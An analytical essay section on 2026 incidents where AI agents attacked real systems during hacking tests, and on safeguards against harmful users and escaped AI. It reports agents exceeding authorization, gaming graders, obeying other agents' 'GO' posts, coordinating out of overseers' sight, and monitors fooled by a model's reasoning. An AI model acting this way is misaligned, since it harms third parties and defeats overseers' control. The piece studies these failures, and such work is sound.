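According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case on August 4, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet after researchers deliberately gave it access. This case is harder to blame on a connection left open by mistake. The institute found no real-world harm.

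### How Anthropic's diagnosis changed

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were simulated. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also identified two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In September, after a longer study, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them.

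For that study, researchers restarted the models partway through the original runs and changed some of the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, although the model acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same computer output piece by piece, without the history of the task. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real, so being mid-task seems to have affected how the model interpreted the evidence.

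The other two models also behaved differently in follow-up tests. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorized it. The research model had seemed the best behaved of the three, but it usually kept attacking when the researchers restarted it. Anthropic now thinks the model's original decision to stop may have been a "lucky outcome".

An AI that serves one person would often have to judge whether that person would approve of a plan. The founder's agent might never deliberately lie to the founder, but it might persuade itself in the middle of a takeover bid that the founder wouldn't mind. It might persuade its overseers too. Anthropic tested new automated monitors that look for reckless behavior in a model's written reasoning, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted Claude's reasoning that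 nothing was real.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) reported that models under test had escaped an isolated environment meant to keep them offline and had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. A smaller number ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

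OpenAI also let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, study the agents' behavior at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another found a shared place to leave messages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. But of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack.

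The agents attacked Hugging Face as part of an attempt to fool a grader. Each agent's task was to break into a particular program through a particular weakness and retrieve the flag. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flags without breaking into anything. But some had read the published paper about the test, and they believed that a grader would check how they had obtained the flag. Many of them hoped that Hugging Face's systems would reveal how this grader worked. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks.

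The agents often knew they were going too far. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one did.

Some of the details may be wrong. The researchers had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR warns that the agents made mistakes and may have described the attackers too charitably. It also couldn't rule out that the agents had lied.

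OpenAI could have stopped the attack at any point by ending the test, but it didn't know the attack was happening. The agents reached the internet on July 8, and Hugging Face shut them out on July 13. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connected its own agents to the break-in, twelve days after they had reached the internet.

### Cheating, persistence and other agents' goals

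OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) blames several habits, beginning with reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task the designers intended. In an older example, an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race.

OpenAI found more elaborate cases in its own training. It had asked one agent to make a post on a practice website show a particular time, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. It had unintentionally been teaching the model to treat limits on its environment as obstacles to get around.

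Anthropic tested a similar explanation by training a model on 80 flawed tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its environment and attack other organizations, and it was willing to give advice on building biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model hadn't gone nearly as far. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can make a model dangerous, but it doesn't establish that this happened to Mythos 5. Anthropic searched its training records and found no single root cause for that model's biased reasoning, and the runs it examined didn't make such reasoning more common.

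Persistence made the cheating worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%, but those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. This may be partly because an agent finishes a solvable task and leaves, but has days to look around when its task is impossible. OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to use the board.

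Persistence is one of the main things a founder would want from an agent, but the founder's instruction could turn out to be impossible too. If a rival makes a better product, there may be no honest way to stay the market leader. An agent that has learned never to give up would then look for other ways, as OpenAI's agents did, whereas a good employee would go back to the founder and explain the problem.

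The agents also adopted goals from one another. One planned to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused when it recognized that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission: "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents in certain settings, and thinks they generalized this to settings where it didn't want them to cooperate.

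Some agents gave up their own chances of success to help the group, volunteering for experiments that could crash their runs so that others could learn from the results. One agent still had a large budget left, but decided that its own prospects were close to zero and that sacrificing itself was "rational". If a founder runs many copies of a loyal agent, each copy might start out serving the founder. But if the copies accept one another's requests as readily as OpenAI's agents did, they could end up working on something the founder never asked for.

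Not all the agents went along. One saw what was happening on the board and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." Another proposed politely emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and asked the others whether they objected. One of the others vetoed the email as an attempt to manipulate a real person. The agent that had proposed it dropped the idea, and the break-in continued.

### Whether the agents were misaligned

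OpenAI has described these events in two ways that seem at odds. In its August post, it called the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". In the technical report, it called them "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations", which sounds as if the models pursued the task too zealously. In July, OpenAI had called the models "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal.

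The descriptions "byproduct" and "misaligned" are compatible, and the technical report uses the word "misaligned" too. A student who steals the answers to an exam is trying to pass it, but isn't doing what the school wanted. Calling the agents' actions a "byproduct" explains why they occurred, and calling them "misaligned" means they weren't what OpenAI wanted. Press coverage also combined the two descriptions. Common Dreams wrote that the models were "essentially just doing their assignment" and that experts call this a classic case of misalignment. It quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute, who stressed that no malicious person was using the AI: "The AI itself was the attacker." On the blog Astral Codex Ten, *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the case a textbook example of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its creators didn't intend.

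The agents that attacked Hugging Face don't seem to have been intent-aligned. OpenAI wanted to learn how well its models could hack in a particular way, and it could not have learned that from a faked result. Agents that worked for days to fool the grader were not trying to give OpenAI what it wanted, and many of them knew they weren't.

The Claude models are harder to judge. Anthropic wanted them to break into a target, and Opus 4.7 thought it was attacking the right one, so this looks more like an honest but reckless mistake.

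| | Limits in the instructions | What the AI did about signs that it had gone too far |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None on where to look for the flag | Knew the company was real, but almost never questioned whether it had permission |
| Claude Mythos 5 | None on where to look for the flag | Explained away strong evidence that the internet was real |
| Anthropic's research model | None on where to look for the flag | Misread the evidence at first, then stopped, but usually continued when researchers restarted it |
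| OpenAI's agents | Use only the intended weakness | Often wrote that the attack was out of scope, and mostly carried on |

"Byproduct" also describes the beginning of the Hugging Face attack better than what came later, when some agents had stopped considering what would help with their own tasks. One wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we’ve diverged into swarm/auxiliary." METR attributes the agents' participation partly to a belief that research into cheating would be useful, and partly to a general inclination to help their peers, which OpenAI had not assigned any of them to do. This is far from a secret plan to take over the world, but it means an agent can drift from its assignment without deciding to abandon it.

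### What the breaches mean for the three answers

People who think that serving one person can be as dangerous as misalignment can cite the breaches as evidence of what a malicious user could do. OpenAI's agents attacked a well-defended company for days with no human directing them. Opus 4.7 attacked a company it knew to be real because it assumed its task covered the attack, and an obedient agent would do the same for a user who deliberately chose that target. Hints that nobody had authorized the attack made Opus 4.7 more careful, but a malicious user would hint that it was authorized. However, nobody in these cases wanted to hurt an outsider, so the breaches don't show how often people would order such an attack.

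The behavior of OpenAI's agents gives some support to the view that capability decides the outcome. Each agent's task was narrow and had a clear end, yet to pass a test they collected passwords, administrator accounts and computing resources, as instrumental convergence would predict. METR had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time, and the AI judged that 66 had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials.

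The agents showed little sign of putting their own survival first. Some of OpenAI's agents risked their own runs for the group, and Anthropic saw no attempt by Claude to copy itself elsewhere in the incidents it described in July. Capability didn't determine how the agents behaved. Anthropic's research model was about as capable as Mythos 5 but did more to check whether its targets were real. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about the lower figure because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation. Capability had more effect on the amount of damage. Claude used basic techniques on systems it could already reach, while OpenAI's agents discovered unknown flaws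 and combined their work.

Someone who regards obedience as a safeguard can fairly reply that these agents weren't obedient, since OpenAI's instructions allowed one method and the agents used others. Clearer instructions also seem to help. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products could make agents more than a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure during the same test.

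OpenAI hadn't set out to build a disobedient model. METR understands that the research model was neither trained only to be helpful nor built to demonstrate dangerous behavior. If a leading company can train a model that ignores its instructions when a task gets hard, a founder who buys an "obedient" agent should want to know how anyone has checked its obedience. The breaches provide much less evidence about whether such an agent would accept shutdown. OpenAI ended its agents' runs from outside, and the Claude runs were over long before Anthropic noticed anything wrong, so neither case shows how an agent responds to an order to stop.

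### Serving a score and serving a person

The biggest difference between these agents and the founder's is that these agents may not have been serving anybody. They occasionally wrote about what "the user" had authorized, but they wrote much more about what a grader would accept. Suppose the founder judges the agent by a market-share figure on a screen. An agent that cares only about the figure could cheat the founder by tampering with the screen. An agent that cares about what the founder wants would leave the screen alone, but it might harm an outsider for the founder's benefit, for example by sabotaging a rival to raise the real market share.

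OpenAI's agents did both kinds of harm at once by attacking Hugging Face to cheat on OpenAI's test. Agents loyal to OpenAI's researchers would have had no reason to cheat, and they would have left Hugging Face alone because the researchers didn't want anyone to attack it. Agents loyal to a user who didn't care what happened to Hugging Face would not have had that reason to leave it alone.

The setting was also unusual, because hacking was the assignment and the developers had turned off many of their products' usual protections. Anthropic thinks that such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and that its standard protections would add another layer of defense. OpenAI describes its own case as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. A founder's agent would normally have more ordinary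 work, but it might run for years and encounter rare conditions in that time.

None of these breaches came close to a catastrophe, though OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". The victims lost private data and had to repair their systems, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. On Stix and colleagues' scale, the breaches would probably count only as deviations, the mildest degree.

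The tests are a poor model of everyday service because a confused agent had no user to ask what to do. The Claude models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run without hearing from a human. But an escaped agent whose user could no longer reach it would be in a similar position. During the attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents found evidence of a massive security breach and wrote "We can notify? No user" as it briefly considered reporting it.

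## Which safeguards work against a dangerous user and against an escaped AI

An escaped agent has only the safeguards it left with, plus whatever obstacles it meets outside. A safeguard that stops a dangerous person may therefore do nothing about an AI that nobody can reach. Three versions of the founder's story show the difference:

- The founder wants to wreck a rival's hospital equipment, and can still direct the agent or switch it off.
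- The founder means well, but the agent has escaped while pursuing market leadership.
- The founder ordered the agent to seize power, and it has escaped and is carrying on with the plan.

### Rules that outrank the user

Developers train most commercial AI to refuse certain requests, whoever makes them. These limits make an AI safer for outsiders by making it less loyal to its user. For example, an agent that refuses to attack the hospital isn't fully user-aligned, because it protects patients the founder doesn't care about.

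OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, including their limits. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the October 2026 version is based on faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation.

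Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the absolute prohibitions unchanged. Some additions would help with an agent like the founder's. Under these, a model should support attempts to correct it or shut it down, and shouldn't delegate an act it is prohibited from doing. It should also treat its side effects as real even when the task looks like a simulation, which Claude Mythos 5 failed to do. But OpenAI also moved the principle on controlling side effects to a level that users can override, although this may change little in practice.

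The Spec also addresses the problem of an AI that obeys an imagined, better-informed version of its founder instead of the real one. A model may point out that the user might regret a decision, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will decide as the user's actual decision.

As Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on character and virtue and less on rules of action. But the January 2026 version contains a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power. Anthropic asks Claude to refuse such help, as some soldiers and officials have done, even if the request comes from Anthropic. If Claude did refuse, it would restore some of the protection lost when a ruler replaces people with machines.

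These rules bind users much better than they bind developers. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, warns that whoever has access to the top level of rules could point the system at any objective. A harmful user who runs the AI company can rewrite the rules. Claude might refuse to help Anthropic's leaders seize power, but Anthropic could train the next Claude to help them.

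### Law above the user

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents should be loyal to the people they serve, but only within the law, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. No single company writes that limit. Under this rule, the founder's agent would refuse to attack the hospital because the attack is a crime, even if nobody would ever find out.

They contrast such an agent with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when this serves its user. A henchman can look law-abiding, like a drug smuggler who never exceeds the speed limit. A user-aligned AI is a henchman unless its user respects the law. It would also be a better accomplice than a human, because it wouldn't betray its user for a lighter sentence, its user could erase its memory, and it might hide its crimes even from the user, who could then deny knowing about them.

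O'Keefe and colleagues expect strong demand for AI henchmen, agents that will break the law for their users. Most people would be horrified if their agent seriously hurt somebody, but many wouldn't mind if it broke the law in minor ways for them, and an agent that refuses is worth less to its buyer. They therefore want the law to require law-following agents where the stakes are high. For example, anyone who wanted to use an agent in government might first have to show that it follows the law. They also consider technical measures to stop henchmen from running on large computing systems.

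One of their stories shows why they focus on government. In 2032, a president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill the opposing candidate. The agents hack the candidate's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge, then imitate the coding style of foreign hackers to hide who did it. A human team might have refused or told someone, and law-following AI agents would have refused.

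Legal scholars used to doubt that AI could be made to follow the law because they assumed someone would have to translate the law into computer code, but language models can read it as it stands. In one set of tests, GPT-4 (2023) applied legal rules correctly 82.2% of the time. Language models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time, but an agent can look them up. The proposal would give AI agents legal duties without giving them rights. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this to a knife that could perceive an imminent murder and retract its blade, which nobody would mind requiring it to do.

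The main weakness of law-following AI is that an agent can do a great deal of damage legally, for example by buying up suppliers and closing their factories. A ruler who controls the legislature can also legalize a harmful plan first, though constitutional rights are harder to remove than ordinary statutes. O'Keefe and colleagues would let an agent take some legal risk, and they leave open which laws it has to follow. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a three-day workshop in August 2025, and the *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) warn that individual participants may disagree with many of the ideas in them.

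### Whether such limits would bind an escaped AI

Some limits, such as a filter that screens the founder's requests, run on the developer's servers and would not apply to a copy of the agent running elsewhere. The effects of training would remain, because they are in the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, and every copy includes those weights.

But an agent with sound limits would rarely escape by its own efforts, because breaking into other people's machines is usually a crime and copying itself out of reach conflicts with a duty to support shutdown. If the agent has done either, its limits have already failed once. The limits offer more protection when the agent didn't cause the escape, for example when the founder lost the only password.

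Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that developers can build lasting legal compliance into an AI. An agent might appear to follow the law during testing and stop when nobody is watching. Its compliance could also weaken without any deception, since a little further training can overwrite earlier training, and an escaped agent may keep learning from its work.

The law has one advantage over a company's rules, which is that an agent can keep reading it after people lose access to the agent. Suppose the founder dies with the only password, and the legislature passes an act requiring ownerless agents to shut down. A law-following agent would obey, even though nobody could log in to it. Strictly speaking, it wouldn't have escaped, because the legislature could still stop it. The act would work just as well if the founder had been malicious. It would fail if the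 agent decided that the act was a forgery, or that a more lenient country's laws applied instead.

### A wider target, and who chooses it

Developers could instead align the AI with the interests of more people, so that it has its own reason to spare the town's factory. This would help as much after an escape as before, because nobody has to enforce it. But it leaves the least room for error of any safeguard, because after an escape nobody can correct a mistake about whose interests count or by how much.

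Somebody has to decide how an agent that serves everyone should weigh losses against gains. Suppose a deal to close a factory would earn the founder 10 and save customers elsewhere 120 through lower prices, while the town would lose 100. If the agent counts everyone's gains and losses equally, the total is +30 and the factory closes. If it counts each loss one and a half times, the total is 130 − 150, or −20, and the factory stays open. Both agents serve everyone, but the town's outcome depends on the weight given to losses, so its residents would probably want to know who chose that weight.

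*Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own goal, but not one its models should pursue autonomously. If OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions for an enormous number of people. That is a fair worry, but letting users' wishes prevail within limits OpenAI has chosen is also a moral judgment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that companies also have a financial reason to favor users, who pay them. They think companies should publish enough about their training for outsiders to see how the companies balance their own interests with those of their users and everyone else.

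A powerful customer may not accept the developer's restrictions. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, arguing that it was retaliation for the company's speech.

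A limit that outsiders may regard as a safeguard can look to the customer like a loss of control. The government has some grounds for its position, since a general needs to know that equipment will work in a war, and voters elected the government but not Anthropic. However, in several of the coup scenarios the harmful user is a head of state, and the developer's limits are among the few obstacles left. The dispute shows that a government can make those limits expensive for the developer, and other developers will have noticed. It doesn't show that anyone in the government was planning a coup.

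### How alignment techniques can help a harmful user

Setting limits and widening the target both require techniques for shaping what an AI does. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that some of these techniques make misuse easier. This claim about particular methods is distinct from their alignment dilemma, which was about aligned AI in general.

The first kind is called learning from feedback. In its best-known form, people compare a model's answers and pick the better ones. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then train the original model to produce answers that the second rates highly. In a variant called constitutional AI, a language model makes the comparisons instead of people. Developers usually want the resulting model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

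Training a model to be helpful and honest also makes it more useful to criminals. Without this training, it might respond to a question about making a poison by rambling or inventing a recipe that doesn't work. Training for harmlessness counteracts this, but attackers can exploit conflicts between the three aims, for example by presenting a dangerous request as one that a helpful assistant should answer. Anyone able to train the model further can also cheaply remove its harmlessness and keep its helpfulness. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that its methods make it "easier to train pernicious systems".

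Representation engineering changes a model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that represent what a neural network is working on as it processes text. Researchers train a separate program to recognize the pattern of activations that goes with a trait such as honesty. Inserting that pattern while the model is running makes the model more honest, and inserting the opposite pattern makes it less honest. An engineer could use the same method to make the founder's agent less inclined to seek power, and another engineer could later use it to make the agent more inclined to do so.

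The techniques differ in who can use them. Anybody with an account can try to trick a model with a clever request. Feedback training requires permission to adjust the model, which some companies sell. Representation engineering requires access to the activations, so only the designers can do it unless somebody publishes or steals the weights.

One objection to the argument is that failing to prevent misuse isn't the same as causing it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree, and base their case on a comparison with a model that has had no alignment training, which would be too unpredictable to carry out anyone's plan. That comparison is a little artificial, since no company could sell such a model, and a superhuman version would be dangerous for other reasons.

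Another objection is that a superhuman agent that wanted to resist misuse would probably succeed. They accept this too, but doubt that developers will build one, because customers don't want an assistant that resists them. Safety researchers often favor corrigible AI, which accepts correction, but anyone who can correct an AI can also redirect it to a new use. An agent might therefore be obedient enough to help a criminal and not robust enough to refuse.

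The argument doesn't apply equally to every technique. Robustness research tries to keep a model's behavior stable on unfamiliar or deceptive inputs, without making it easier to give the model new goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see no direct route from this work to catastrophic misuse, although a perfectly robust model with bad goals would be very hard to fix. They examined only a few techniques and say their conclusion is necessarily speculative.

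Even if they are right, alignment may still be worth it. For example, better alignment techniques might cut the chance of an AI takeover from 20% to 5% but raise the chance of catastrophic misuse from 2% to 10%. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would fall from about 22% to about 15%. The chance of misuse would have to rise above 17% to cancel the benefit. These numbers are invented, and someone who expects thousands of people to own such an AI might well put the chance of misuse above 17%.

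After an escape, the founder can no longer use any of these techniques on the agent, but other people might. Every copy on a rented machine includes the agent's weights, so the machine's owner could capture them and retrain the agent to serve someone else. An agent that escaped from a well-meaning founder could then end up serving a harmful user.

### Limits on access

The remaining safeguards restrict what the AI can do or who can have it, without changing its aims. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes three ways to keep dangerous AI away from "rogue actors", its term for terrorist groups and small pariah states. Governments would track advanced AI chips and stop smuggling, perhaps with chips that report their location. Companies and governments would protect model weights from theft. Developers would build in measures to detect and block malicious use, much as DNA synthesis companies screen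 orders for known pathogens.

The founder isn't a terrorist and would probably pass all of these checks, and a president would be running them. For powerful states, the paper relies on deterrence instead. If a state tried to gain total dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the effort, through anything from covert interference with training to physical attacks on data centers. This might stop a would-be world ruler, but it could also start a war. The paper recommends building data centers far from cities.

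Tracking the location of computer chips could also help against an escaped agent, because the agent needs chips to run on. Governments that knew where the chips were could ask their owners to check them for the agent. An agent with money could still rent computing power, so the owners would have to check who their customers are. Those checks might irritate law-abiding small businesses.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already restrict access to some models by releasing them to selected partners first. If a model is good at finding security flaws, these partners can repair their systems before criminals get the model. But the partners also gain an ability that nobody else can match, and outsiders have to trust that the company chose them well. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that publishing the weights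 would avoid that concentration of power and help independent researchers. However, nobody could then take the model back from a harmful user.

### Limits on capability

Developers can limit what an AI can do by leaving dangerous material, such as instructions for cyberattacks, out of its training data. This matters most for models with public weights, because anyone with the right skills can train away their refusals.

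A model that escapes can leave a filter behind, but it still lacks any knowledge the developer removed. Removal therefore helps in all three of the founder's cases, though only slightly if general programming skill can replace most of what the developer took out. An agent could also look up the missing material. Removal hurts security teams that wanted to test their own defenses with the model as much as it hurts criminals.

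Aguirre proposes a much stronger limit, a set of hard caps on the computing power anyone may use to train or run AI. People could still build powerful tools, but not systems that are highly autonomous, broadly general and superhuman all at once. Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the caps because only a handful of companies make the specialized chips. If the caps held, neither a dictator nor a well-meaning founder would have a superhuman agent to misuse or lose control of. But people would give up any benefits that only such an agent could provide, and the caps would eventually need international agreement. A government that secretly exceeded them would have a large advantage over everyone who obeyed.

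Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow development rather than cap it. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI is increasingly helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face showed how a group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked machines. In his view, an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it studying how today's models go wrong.

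The plan begins by placing outside evaluators in each AI company, with access much like an employee's. Democratic countries would then coordinate limits on the pace of AI progress, and later seek agreement with authoritarian countries. The evaluators could help guard against a harmful user whom most safeguards miss, the head of an AI company, who would find it harder to train a secret loyalty into a model with outsiders working there.

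In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in November that would require testing and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), the legislation would also block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei still opposes a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

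Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, while its rivals were free to continue. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic gave up a promise to stop training models that crossed certain danger thresholds, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company argued that the world might become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards.

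Slowing everyone down would avoid this problem but raises the question of who sets the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A slower race would tend to preserve the leader's position, including when the leader is a government that sets the pace and keeps the most capable systems for itself. But slower progress gives courts, voters and rival companies more time to notice a founder with alarming plans, provided the founder's own AI slows down too.

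### How the safeguards compare

| Safeguard | Harmful user, AI under control | Well-meaning user, escaped AI | Harmful user, escaped AI | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters and account bans | Help while the AI runs on the developer's servers | No help | No help | They block some legitimate work |
| Refusals and rules from training | Help, except against whoever trains the AI | May hold if the AI didn't cause the escape | May hold if the user didn't remove them first | The developer decides what users may do |
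| Law-following AI | Helps unless the plan is legal or the user makes the law | Helps if the AI still obeys new laws | Helps if the AI still obeys laws the user can't change | The AI is less useful to its buyer |
| Wider alignment target | Helps if the user can't retrain the AI | Helps a great deal if the developers got it right | Helps if the user didn't change it first | Somebody chooses whose interests count, and mistakes may be permanent |
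| Removing dangerous knowledge | Helps slightly | Helps slightly | Helps slightly | Defenders lose the knowledge too |
| Restricting models and chips | Helps against people without access | Makes it harder for the AI to spread | Makes it harder for the AI to spread | Power goes to those who keep access |
| Slowing or capping capability | Limits the damage if the limit covers the user too | Limits the damage and makes containment more likely | Limits the damage and makes containment more likely | Benefits arrive later, and rivals have to agree |

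An escaped AI with a harmful user is the hardest case, because the user may have had months to prepare. A well-meaning user has no reason to tamper with the AI's refusals, so they are still in place when it escapes. A harmful user who can retrain the AI would remove them first, along with its respect for the law and any concern for outsiders. That would leave only obstacles outside the AI, such as a shortage of chips or other people's AIs.

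This also affects how much protection several safeguards give together. Refusals, respect for the law and a wider target all come from training, so one round of retraining could remove all three. If a harmful founder has a 20% chance of managing that, the three together will fail at least 20% of the time. If they instead failed independently, each 20% of the time, all three would fail together only 0.8% of the time. Replacing one of the trained safeguards with a limit on chips would help more than adding a fourth rule to the training, as long as the founder doesn't own the chips.
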